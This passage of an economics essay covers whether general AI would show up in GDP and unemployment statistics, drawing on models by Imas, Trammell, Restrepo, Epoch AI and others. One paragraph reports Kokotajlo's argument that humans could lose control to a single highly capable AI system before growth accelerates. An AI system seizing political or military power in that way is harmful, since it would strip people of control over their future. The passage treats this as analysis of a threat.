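Diffusion is only one possible explanation for the contrast between AI's test scores and the economic statistics. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that tests measure the wrong unit. Tests compare an AI with one person, but firms compete with other firms, and a firm combines people who are good at different things.

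In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. The formula for a firm's competence penalises weaknesses heavily, so a coder or a writer working alone rates only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and rates 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would rate 3, higher than any individual but lower than the team. It might count as general AI by the standard of the average adult, yet it would not drive human firms out of business.

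The paper distinguishes competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers combine their efforts as a firm grows. Better competence raises output per worker in firms of every size. Better coordination allows firms to be larger. In the paper's example, the number of workers at which a firm is most productive is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is the average coordination score. People in the example score 0.75, so their best firm has 6 workers. At 0.9 it has about 16, and at 0.99 it has 174. At a score of 1 the formula breaks down, because past that point a bigger firm is always more productive per worker, and one giant AI firm can take over any market large enough to absorb its output. People cannot reach that score because their attention is limited and they misunderstand one another. Identical copies of an AI might, since they can hand over everything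 they know about a task.

An AI passes one threshold when it is more competent than any person at every task, and another when its coordination score exceeds 1. Imas and colleagues associate improvements in competence mainly with gradual change, and improvements in coordination with the possibility of sudden change. How sudden the change is depends on whether AI replaces workers inside firms or whole firms lose to AI-only rivals. In one simulation, a firm employs both people and AI, and its human specialists lose their jobs a few at a time as the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. In another, people work in separate firms while the AI's coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until its coordination score reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

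In these simulations, the sudden loss of jobs comes at 0.85, well before the threshold at 1, so a society that watched only for the threshold could be unprepared. The "gradual" loss of jobs happens without a jump, but it could still be fast. Task skills rise by just 10 percent between the first job losses and the last, and a fast-improving technology might make that gain in a few months.

The evidence suggests that AI is still well short of the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that the output of AI agents working together grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents raises output by only 40 to 60 percent. They caution that this understates the value of AI teams, because teams also finish sooner. In a September 2026 interview that they cite, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs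 to coordination among agents and the rest to the abilities of single agents.

HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports an MIT study of thousands of real work tasks, which found that AI's abilities have risen steadily rather than in sudden surges. In Imas and colleagues' model, however, steady improvement can still have a sudden effect. They warn that an economy close to the tipping point could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small for any benchmark to detect. In that case, statistics that show little change this year would be a poor guide to next year's.

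Imas and colleagues repeatedly say that their model is not a forecast, and it leaves out the kind of delay that David described. It compares the economy before and after each improvement in AI, assuming that firms can form, grow and close instantly. A real AI-only firm would have no old factory to rebuild, but it would still need time to win contracts and build data centres. The change that follows crossing the threshold might therefore take several years. To anticipate this change, Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output varies with the number of identical copies of an AI, and tracking how much firms spend on AI compared with their human payroll.

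## What GDP leaves out

Slow diffusion can explain why growth is ordinary now, but it implies that growth will pick up later. A stronger claim is that growth might never pick up, however useful general AI becomes. GDP is based on what people pay for goods and services. If AI made life much better without raising what people pay, GDP might hardly change.

### How a real gain can go unrecorded

Most people pay nothing for AI. In May 2025, 15.5 million people, about 4 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users, had its standard paid subscription (Coyle and Poquiz, *Making AI Count*, 2025). A personal subscription counts as consumer spending (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026), so it appears in GDP quickly. Free users add nothing to recorded consumption. Advertising pays for some free services and appears in the accounts, but advertisers pay for the number of viewers,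 not how much those viewers benefit from the service.

AI can also replace paid work with a free service. Suppose a woman would have paid a translator 100 dollars to translate her grandmother's letters, but uses a free chatbot instead. Recorded spending on translation is 100 dollars lower, although she gets the same translation. Similarly, *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) describes people who used to buy a camera and a phone and now buy a smartphone for the price of the phone. Consumers are better off by the price of the camera, and recorded spending falls by the same amount.

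The fall in GDP may not last. If the woman spends the 100 dollars she kept on restaurant meals, total spending returns to its earlier level. GDP then doesn't include her gain, but it doesn't decline either. If the customer is a publisher, GDP includes more of the gain, because people still pay for the translated books and output rises once the translator produces something else. GDP therefore leaves out the benefits of free AI mainly when households use it for themselves.

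Improvements in quality are hard to record even when people do pay. If a chatbot subscription stays at 20 dollars a month while the chatbot becomes twice as good, statisticians should treat the price as having halved when they calculate real growth, but they may record no change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began adjusting smartphone prices for improved features only in January 2018, more than ten years after the first iPhone. Public services are even harder to measure, because statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. If AI let a tax office do the same work with half the staff, the office's recorded output could fall.

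In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong gives an example in which productivity appears to decline. To sell the same product, Amazon will also need a language model, computers to run it and people to program it. Customers benefit because they can ask for things in ordinary language, but the accounts show only more resources going into the same sale.

People may also take the benefit as free time. If AI doubled what everyone produced in an hour and everyone worked half as long, GDP would stay the same, but labour productivity, or output per hour, would double. The gain would be absent from both figures only if people finished their work early but stayed at their desks, because that time would still be counted as hours worked.

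Finally, a fast-improving product can become so cheap that it adds little to measured growth. Real growth is an average of the growth in each product's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose AI services start at 10 percent of spending, people use twice as many each year, and the price falls by 60 percent a year. Spending on them shrinks by a fifth each year (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). They add about 10 percentage points to growth in the first year. Ten years later, people use about a thousand times as many, but the services make up about 1 percent of spending and add about 1 point. This is the bottleneck argument in terms of spending. It explains why growth might slow later, but a sector that starts out large cannot become nearly free without first producing a burst of recorded growth.

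### What people would accept to give up a service

Economists can estimate the missing value by asking how much people would want to be paid to give up a service. In 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each of 2,885 US Facebook users a random sum between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month. To give people a reason to answer honestly, they carried out the decisions of one in every 200 participants and checked online that anyone they paid stayed off. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that half of users would give up Facebook for a month for $42 or less. Counting this value would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth from 2003 to 2017.

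They also estimated that better smartphone cameras added about 0.63 percentage points a year to the growth of consumers' welfare. That is surprisingly large for one feature of one product, and the estimate comes from an experiment in a Dutch university laboratory, whose participants may not resemble the general population.

A larger study, *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), surveyed nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries about ten services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp. It valued the services at about 6 percent of those countries' combined GDP. The US figure was 1.29 trillion dollars a year, according to NBER's summary, *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* (2023). Four of the study's eight authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, and another did at the time.

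In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked US users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for between $1 and $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average sum wanted for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median sum | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
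| Total value a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

An earlier estimate by three of the same economists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. The main AI companies' US revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion.

The total of 172 billion dollars is very uncertain. Unlike those in the Facebook experiment, the offers were hypothetical, so nobody lost access or received money. The answers also varied widely. About 12 percent of people refused even 500 dollars, and the calculation counts them at 500 each, which contributes 60 dollars of the 124.50 average. If they would have demanded 2,000 dollars, the total would be about 420 billion. Multiplying the number of users by the median instead gives only 16 billion. The typical user seems to value AI chatbots much less than the typical Facebook user valued Facebook, while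 a minority would find them very hard to give up.

These surveys give good reason to think that people get far more value from AI than they pay for it. But even 420 billion dollars is little more than 1 percent of US GDP, so the surveys do not suggest that GDP is already missing explosive economic growth.

### The internet as a test case

The internet changed how people shop, find their way, meet partners and spend their evenings. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the internet "barely had any impact on GDP". That is slightly too strong, because information technology helped cause the productivity surge after 1995. But smartphones and social networks spread after 2004, just as labour productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year to an average of 1.3 percent through 2015.

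Some economists suspected that the productivity slowdown was an illusion because statisticians were failing to count new digital products. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) calculates that US output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate. To account for the whole slowdown, the uncounted output would have to be at least that large, which is 15 percent of GDP, or $8,400 per person.

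Syverson then looked for the missing output. Most estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers came to less than 5 percent of it. The largest, which valued the time people spent online at their hourly wage, implied a gain of 842 billion dollars since 2004, less than a third of the missing output. According to official figures, prices in the digital industries had fallen by about 15 percent since the slowdown began, but they would have had to fall by 65 percent to account for the gap. Productivity growth had also slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data, and the slowdown was no larger in countries where broadband was common or the technology industry was large.

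Syverson explained in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018) that the gap had grown to about 4 trillion dollars by 2018, while the largest estimate of the internet's value was about 900 billion. The later figure of 1.29 trillion for ten digital services is higher, but part of that value already existed in 2004, when people were using Google and Amazon, and only the increase in uncounted value matters for growth. GDP never included most of what people got from radio and television either.

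The internet therefore supports a modest version of the claim. A technology can transform daily life while trend growth hardly changes, and official figures can miss a real part of the benefit. But measurement error seems to explain less than half of the growth shortfall after 2004.

### Hiding growth of 10 percent a year

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even people who think GDP is the wrong measure should accept a marked change in its growth rate as a good proxy for fundamental economic change. Measurement errors would undermine this proxy only if they were much larger than any economists have found.

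In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that advised the US Senate, estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make real growth look too low. Statisticians had adopted many of its proposals by 2004. The table compares the commission's estimate with the others. They measure somewhat different things, so only their rough sizes can be compared.

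| Possible source of hidden growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2003 to 2017 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Ten digital services in the US, if their value built up over 20 years | About 0.25 |
| Generative AI used by US consumers, 2025 to 2026 | About 0.3 |
| Smartphone cameras | 0.63 |
| Errors in the US consumer price index, as estimated in 1996 | 1.1 |
| Needed to explain away the slowdown after 2004 | 1.5 |
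| Needed to make growth of 10 percent look like 2 percent | 8 |

If the US economy grew 10 percent a year and statisticians missed 8 points of that growth, they would overlook about 2.5 trillion dollars of output in the first year and at least that much more each year after. The first year's amount alone is roughly 15 times the total estimated value of generative AI to consumers. After eleven years, the missing output would equal about 130 percent of recorded GDP. Syverson looked for missing output worth 15 percent of GDP after eleven years of slower growth and could not find it.

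It is also unclear what all this uncounted output would be. If AI could do only desk work, much of the gain might reach households as free advice, entertainment and software. But general AI in the strict sense could also build houses, grow food and repair cars, which people pay for and statisticians count fairly well.

Some economists say that general AI might even lower GDP. Cunningham has heard this offered as an explanation for experts' moderate growth forecasts. He replies that experts who believe this should give a wider range in both directions, but that in one survey even the low end of their forecasts was higher if AI progressed rapidly.

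### When GDP growth and prosperity come apart

A better argument for the claim comes from *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026), which shows that real GDP growth can fall when people become better off, even if statisticians measure every price and quantity correctly.

Suppose an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had without it, and now they have music too. But nobody can enjoy unlimited food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth is an average weighted by spending, so it falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

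Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are free and unlimited, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If AI kept inventing desirable products, each scarce at first, spending could keep moving to the scarce ones. GDP growth might then stay moderate while older products became practically unlimited. Surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a service would not solve this problem, because it arises from people changing what they buy as they get richer. No single growth rate can therefore fully describe how much better off they are.

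Trammell accepts that richer countries are generally better places to live and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over the centuries. But he thinks that, of two possible futures, the one with slower GDP growth may be better. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's proxy, because steady growth would not rule out great change, though a large jump in growth would still be a sign of it.

Even so, Trammell expects general AI to show up in GDP. His central case for a fully automated economy is growth far above 30 percent a year, because robots that could make everything, including more robots, could multiply extremely fast. He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will hold GDP growth to less than about ten times its present rate. Overall, he thinks peak growth is as likely to be above ten times today's rate as below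 it. In the US, ten times today's rate would be about 20 percent a year, which would be hard to miss. So general AI might not show up in GDP, but even Trammell, who makes the best case for this, gives it much less than even odds.

### Important events without growth

AI could have important effects that don't show up in GDP. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control of the future to AI before growth accelerates. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and replacing workers cheaply in millions of jobs. Gaining political or military power might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

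Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo does not consider the argument conclusive, and he thinks the decisive events could also coincide with faster growth or follow it by years.

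The example depends on using figures for the whole world. Statistics for Mexico alone, if anyone had kept them, would have shown a catastrophe in the sixteenth century, when disease and conquest killed most of the population.

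## Whether machines that can do all work must cause unemployment

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and US unemployment has shown no long-run increase. This history counts against the assumption that a machine able to do everyone's work would leave most people without work. People rely on that assumption when they infer from low unemployment that general AI is not here.

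### Why people still had jobs after past automation

The share of US workers in farming fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) notes that the share of the population in paid work nevertheless rose over the century.

An invented shirt factory illustrates how this happens. It employs 100 people at 200 dollars a day, and they make 1,000 shirts a day, which sell for 20 dollars each. A new machine, which costs almost nothing, doubles what each person makes, and competition halves the price to 10 dollars. Customers now buy 1,500 shirts a day, so the factory needs only 75 people. But customers now spend 15,000 dollars a day on shirts instead of 20,000. If they spend the other 5,000 on haircuts and restaurant meals, that is enough to employ 25 more hairdressers and cooks at 200 dollars a day, replacing the 25 jobs lost at the factory.

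Sometimes demand grows so much that even the automated occupation does not shrink. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by over 40 percent, partly because of deregulation. Tellers also spent more time selling loans and credit cards. But the number of tellers has fallen since 2010 as customers have moved to online banking.

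People also find new kinds of work. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. The two effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

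Changes in wages can also limit unemployment. People who lose their work to a machine compete for other jobs, which holds down pay there and makes it worthwhile for employers to hire more of them. In Autor's example, a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less as automation advances.

Economists use the term "lump of labour" fallacy for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Someone who believed this would overlook what customers do with the money they save, and so would expect the 25 shirt-makers to stay jobless. In 1964, fears of this kind led President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a commission on automation. It concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but it took the disruption seriously enough to recommend government jobs for people who could not find others, and a guaranteed minimum income.

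### When machines can do the new jobs too

People now often cite the fallacy in response to fears about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited it when he called an AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz points out that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without destroying jobs on a catastrophic scale. But the AI of 2012 could do little more than recognise pictures and speech, so its effect on jobs is a poor guide to the effect of a machine that could do all work.

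In the shirt example, 25 people found other work because customers spent their savings on haircuts and meals that people provided. If machines could cut hair and cook for less, customers would still spend the 5,000 dollars and there would be just as much work to do, but the money would go to the machines' owners. History is reassuring only as long as people can do some work that machines cannot, so somebody can reject the lump of labour fallacy and still expect people to lose their jobs.

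The blog post *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, co-written by Seyed Hosseini, argues that employment need not fall at all if AI automates 99 percent of tasks. People could move into the remaining 1 percent, provided that enough of them could learn the skills and there was enough demand for the work. Employment might therefore stay high until automation was nearly complete. If general AI means a system with a few gaps in its abilities, low unemployment is weak evidence that it hasn't arrived.

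### Comparative advantage

People might keep their jobs even if AI could do every task better. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith explains why with an example. An hour of computing can run either an AI doctor, whose work is worth 1,000 dollars, or an AI electrical engineer, whose work is worth 2,000 dollars. A human doctor's hour is worth 200 dollars. Suppose her hour would be worth only 20 dollars as an engineer, and that one hour of computing and one hour of her time are available.

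| The AI's hour | The doctor's hour | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Engineering | $1,020 |
| Engineering | None | $2,000 |
| Engineering | Medicine | $2,200 |

Suppose an AI is five times as good as a doctor at medicine but a hundred times as good as she is at engineering. The AI is more useful as an engineer, so she sees the patients. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less engineering work for each patient than the AI would. Even a person who is worse than the AI at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

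The argument depends on AI time being scarce. If there were enough computers to do all the engineering and medicine anyone wanted, nobody would have to choose between them. Smith replies that people will always have to choose, because AI would make society richer, and richer people would find more uses for AI and bid up its price. But new uses need not raise the price. Computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1950s, even though people have kept finding new uses for it.

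### Why a job may not pay a living wage

The price of AI time also limits what the doctor can earn. The AI does in 12 minutes what takes her an hour, so she can't charge more for an hour than 12 minutes of AI time costs.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Most the doctor can charge for an hour |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 |

She can find work in every row if she accepts the wage, and her comparative advantage is still in medicine. The blog post *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but Europe has about 90 percent fewer horses than in 1890.

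Smith takes the comparison with horses seriously. Horses needed city land and human care, and once cars arrived, people had more profitable uses for both. People likewise need land and energy, which AI's owners could also use. Comparative advantage can keep wages high if the main limit on AI is something people do not need, such as chips. It may not if AI's owners can outbid other people for necessities. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent that, and he favours some limit on data centres' use of land and energy. When he reposted the 2024 essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called plentiful, well-paid jobs possible, not guaranteed.

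An essay from the research group Epoch AI describes how wages could fall below subsistence, the amount a person needs to stay alive. It assumes that AI can replace people in all work, including physical work. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and that amount shrinks when more workers share the same equipment. In the standard production formula, if AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and capital stays the same, wages fall by 54 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages do not change.

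Capital might not keep up with labour at first. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would take a huge amount of planning and slow permitting. In the longer run capital can catch up, but the supply of land is fixed. Suppose that labour receives 60 percent of income, capital 30 and land 10. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages halve. But doubling total factor productivity would cancel that loss, so Epoch AI finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years after general AI arrived.

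Epoch AI is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, more AI workers would push wages down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. With general AI, the lower limit would be the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

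Epoch AI puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three before 2045 and two in three within a century. These are guesses, and a shortage of land alone can hardly justify the 2045 estimate, because it lowers wages slowly in the calculation above. That estimate depends more on AI workers multiplying much faster than the equipment they use. Even if wages did fall below subsistence, people would not necessarily starve, since they could live on dividends, government benefits or charity.

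### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes AI that can do all economically valuable work, but finds that total wages would be no lower than before. In his model, each task uses computing power, or "compute". The supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, which he says includes producing food and energy and advancing science, has to grow if output is to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. Output can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. A fixed number of people can't do ever more bottleneck work, so machines eventually do at least some of every kind. People may keep doing all of some kinds of supplementary work, because they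 do it so cheaply that using compute for it isn't worthwhile.

Once machines can supply all the bottleneck work, and leaving aside work that only people do, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone who works, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. People and machines are now simply two sources of the same thing. A person's wage is therefore *A* times the compute needed to replace them at whatever they do that takes the most compute. People who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate it.

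In a hypothetical country, 100 workers each earned 40,000 dollars a year before general AI. Now one unit of compute can replace one worker, and each unit adds 50,000 dollars of output a year.

| | Units of compute | People working | Yearly wage | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before general AI | 0 | 100 | $40,000 | $4 million | 100 percent |
| After | 100 | 100 | $50,000 | $10 million | 50 percent |
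| Later | 1,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $55 million | 9 percent |
| Much later | 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $505 million | 1 percent |

Everyone still has a job, and wages are a quarter higher than at the start, but almost all income goes to the owners of compute. If half the workers in the last row stopped working, output would fall by only 0.5 percent, which explains the paper's title.

To show that total wages cannot fall, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without AI and return to the old methods. In the invented country, each worker in the zone would earn 40,000 dollars. Employers outside would have to pay at least that much on average, because otherwise the workers would be better off in the zone. The group must have the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, so the argument applies only to the average wage. Translators, for instance, could earn much less than before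 if replacing one took very little compute.

Several assumptions carry this result:

- Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also needed land, they would have to outbid AI's owners for it. Restrepo concedes that the proof then fails, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land would still rise in total, but that would not help workers who own no land.
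- Each extra unit of compute eventually adds the same amount of output, however much compute there already is. If a shortage of land made it add less and less, wages would fall with it, as Epoch AI expects.
- Employers compete for workers and pay them what they add to output.
- Enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked one.
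- Everyone can find work at the going wage.

Because of the last assumption, the model is no evidence that unemployment would stay low. Restrepo explains what people would earn if they all had jobs, but does not examine whether they could find work.

### Unemployment, withdrawal, lower wages and a lower labour share

General AI could harm workers without raising unemployment. Four outcomes that people often merge can happen separately.

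| Outcome | What happens | When it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | People look for work and do not find it | Job losses outpace the search for new jobs, or pay cannot fall to what employers would offer |
| Withdrawal from the labour force | People stop looking | Benefits, savings or free time are worth more to them than the wages on offer |
| Lower wages | People work for less | They have no other income, and pay can fall freely |
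| Lower labour share | Workers receive a smaller fraction of income, perhaps with higher pay | Output grows faster than total wages |

The same machine can affect different labor statistics depending on the law. Suppose AI can do a bookkeeper's work for 5 dollars an hour. With no minimum wage and no benefits, she may work for 5 dollars an hour too, and the unemployment rate won't change. If the law requires employers to pay her at least 15 dollars, nobody hires her, and she counts as unemployed for as long as she keeps looking for work. If the government pays everyone a comfortable basic income, she may stop looking, and the participation rate falls instead.

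Hosseini and his co-author argue that permanent unemployment gets too much attention. In their view, globalisation and computers have hurt people largely by lowering their real wages, not by causing mass unemployment.

### Why speed matters

People need time to find other work, so fast automation can cause high unemployment even if everyone eventually gets a new job. The number of people between jobs is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the years it takes them to find work. The table gives the extra unemployment, as a percentage of all workers.

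| Workers displaced each year | If finding work takes 3 months | If it takes 1 year | If it takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 percent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 percent | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |

The top row matches the decline of US farming between 1940 and 1980, when its share of employment fell by almost 4 percentage points a decade. That was slow enough for much of the change to happen as farmers retired and their children took other jobs. At 10 percent a year, most people would have to change occupation mid-career. If each change took two years, unemployment would rise almost to the level of the Great Depression. Finding work would probably also take longer with so many people looking at once.

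Workers' losses may be gradual or sudden, depending on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers can move to other tasks within their skills until AI can do all of those too, and then their pay drops at once.

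Comparative advantage could also shift faster than people can train. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine, medical schools declining, and AI then becoming too valuable in other work to use on patients ten years later. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* accepts the standard reply to the lump of labour fallacy but warns that government spending and interest-rate changes could come too late to help with short-term disruption.

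### Growth without job losses, and job losses without growth

In Restrepo's model, output can grow very fast with no unemployment. Conversely, unemployment can rise sharply with little growth in output if AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Suppose firms replace a tenth of all workers, who each earn 40,000 dollars a year, with AI that costs 39,000 dollars per worker replaced. Those workers' pay comes to about 6 percent of GDP, and the firms save a fortieth of it, or 0.15 percent of GDP. Until the workers find something else to do, unemployment could rise by ten percentage points while output hardly changed.

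High unemployment also tends to reduce growth, because output rises more when displaced workers move to other tasks. If the 25 former shirt-makers had stayed unemployed, the country would have gained 500 shirts a day but no extra haircuts or meals. That loss would matter unless machines were adding output very quickly.

### Whether lost wages could shrink the economy

So far the shirt-makers' customers have spent whatever they saved. Jaron Lanier, in *Who Owns the Future?*, and Martin Ford, in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, worry that automation could end this spending, because workers are also customers. If most people lose their wages, firms may have nobody to sell to.

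In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the worry with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners buy only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

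Imas then works out when this could happen in a simple model, where

output = basic spending / (1 − *m*)

and *m* is the part of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labour share of 60 percent, *m* is 0.62, and basic spending of 38 gives an output of 100. General AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent, which lowers *m* to 0.235. It also makes goods cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so basic spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

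The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. If basic spending doubled to 76, output would be about 99, almost the same as before. The simple model also leaves out investment, so the money that owners save is not spent on anything. Normally their savings would push interest rates down until firms borrowed the money to invest. Imas finds that output could still collapse if rates could not fall far enough. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15 to over 50 percent of output, and firms would not invest that much to serve customers who could not pay.

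Imas concludes that advanced AI probably won't shrink the economy, though weak demand could slow its growth. For the economy to shrink, the labour share would have to fall very far, owners run out of things they wanted, and governments do nothing. People have so far kept finding new things to want. Autor calculates that an average US worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people preferred to earn and spend more. A government could also give people money to spend, with little risk of inflation while many machines were idle. Imas favours a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does.

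Automation could also shrink output by reducing saving. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, which Imas describes, young people save for retirement out of their wages, and their savings pay for the economy's capital. Longer-lasting software eventually lowers wages, so people save less and capital shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to respond.

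### Whether people will pay for human work

Owners who have enough machine-made goods might spend their money on other people's work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending and jobs to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where a person is part of what the customer buys. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, live performance and crafts. He notes that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

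Household spending offers some support. In 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for one made with AI. The experiment is better evidence about collecting art than about nursing. Imas counts nearly 50 million US jobs in relational work, but many of those workers have jobs because no machine can yet replace them. It is unclear how many customers would insist on a person if a machine could do the work.

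Philip Trammell asks whether such preferences could keep the labour share high in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with an example in which they do. People's satisfaction is

*u* = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods each person has and *L* is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Suppose each person always has one unit of human services. With one unit of machine-made goods, people spend 9 percent of their money on human services. With five units they spend 52 percent, and with ten units 99 percent, because they hardly want any more goods.

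Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably approach zero. Other things besides human work will stay scarce, and spending on weapons or lawsuits could keep growing because each side wants to outdo the other. Human services also take up customers' time, so someone with a much better way to spend the evening might skip a concert by human musicians even if it were free.

Above all, people and machines will keep inventing new products. The original Coca-Cola's share of US soft-drink sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because companies developed so many alternatives. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unaware that people would invent cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people with enough horses, cheese and tents would eventually spend all their money on singers.

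Imas replies that his claim is narrower. He expects relational work to remain a substantial part of rich economies, though the labour share may fall. Both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer US households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet the US labour share fell as the country grew richer. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to future spending, because they choose from today's products and AI will help invent new ones. He adds that the rich have spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages, but performers still receive almost none of total spending.

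Trammell has the better argument about the labour share, but a tiny share can still provide a good living. If output grew a hundredfold and the labour share fell from 60 to 2 percent, total pay would still more than triple. Whether most people benefited would depend on how many people shared that pay, since a few famous entertainers could receive most of it.

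## What has happened to jobs so far

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1 percent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. The labour force shrank by a million over the year.

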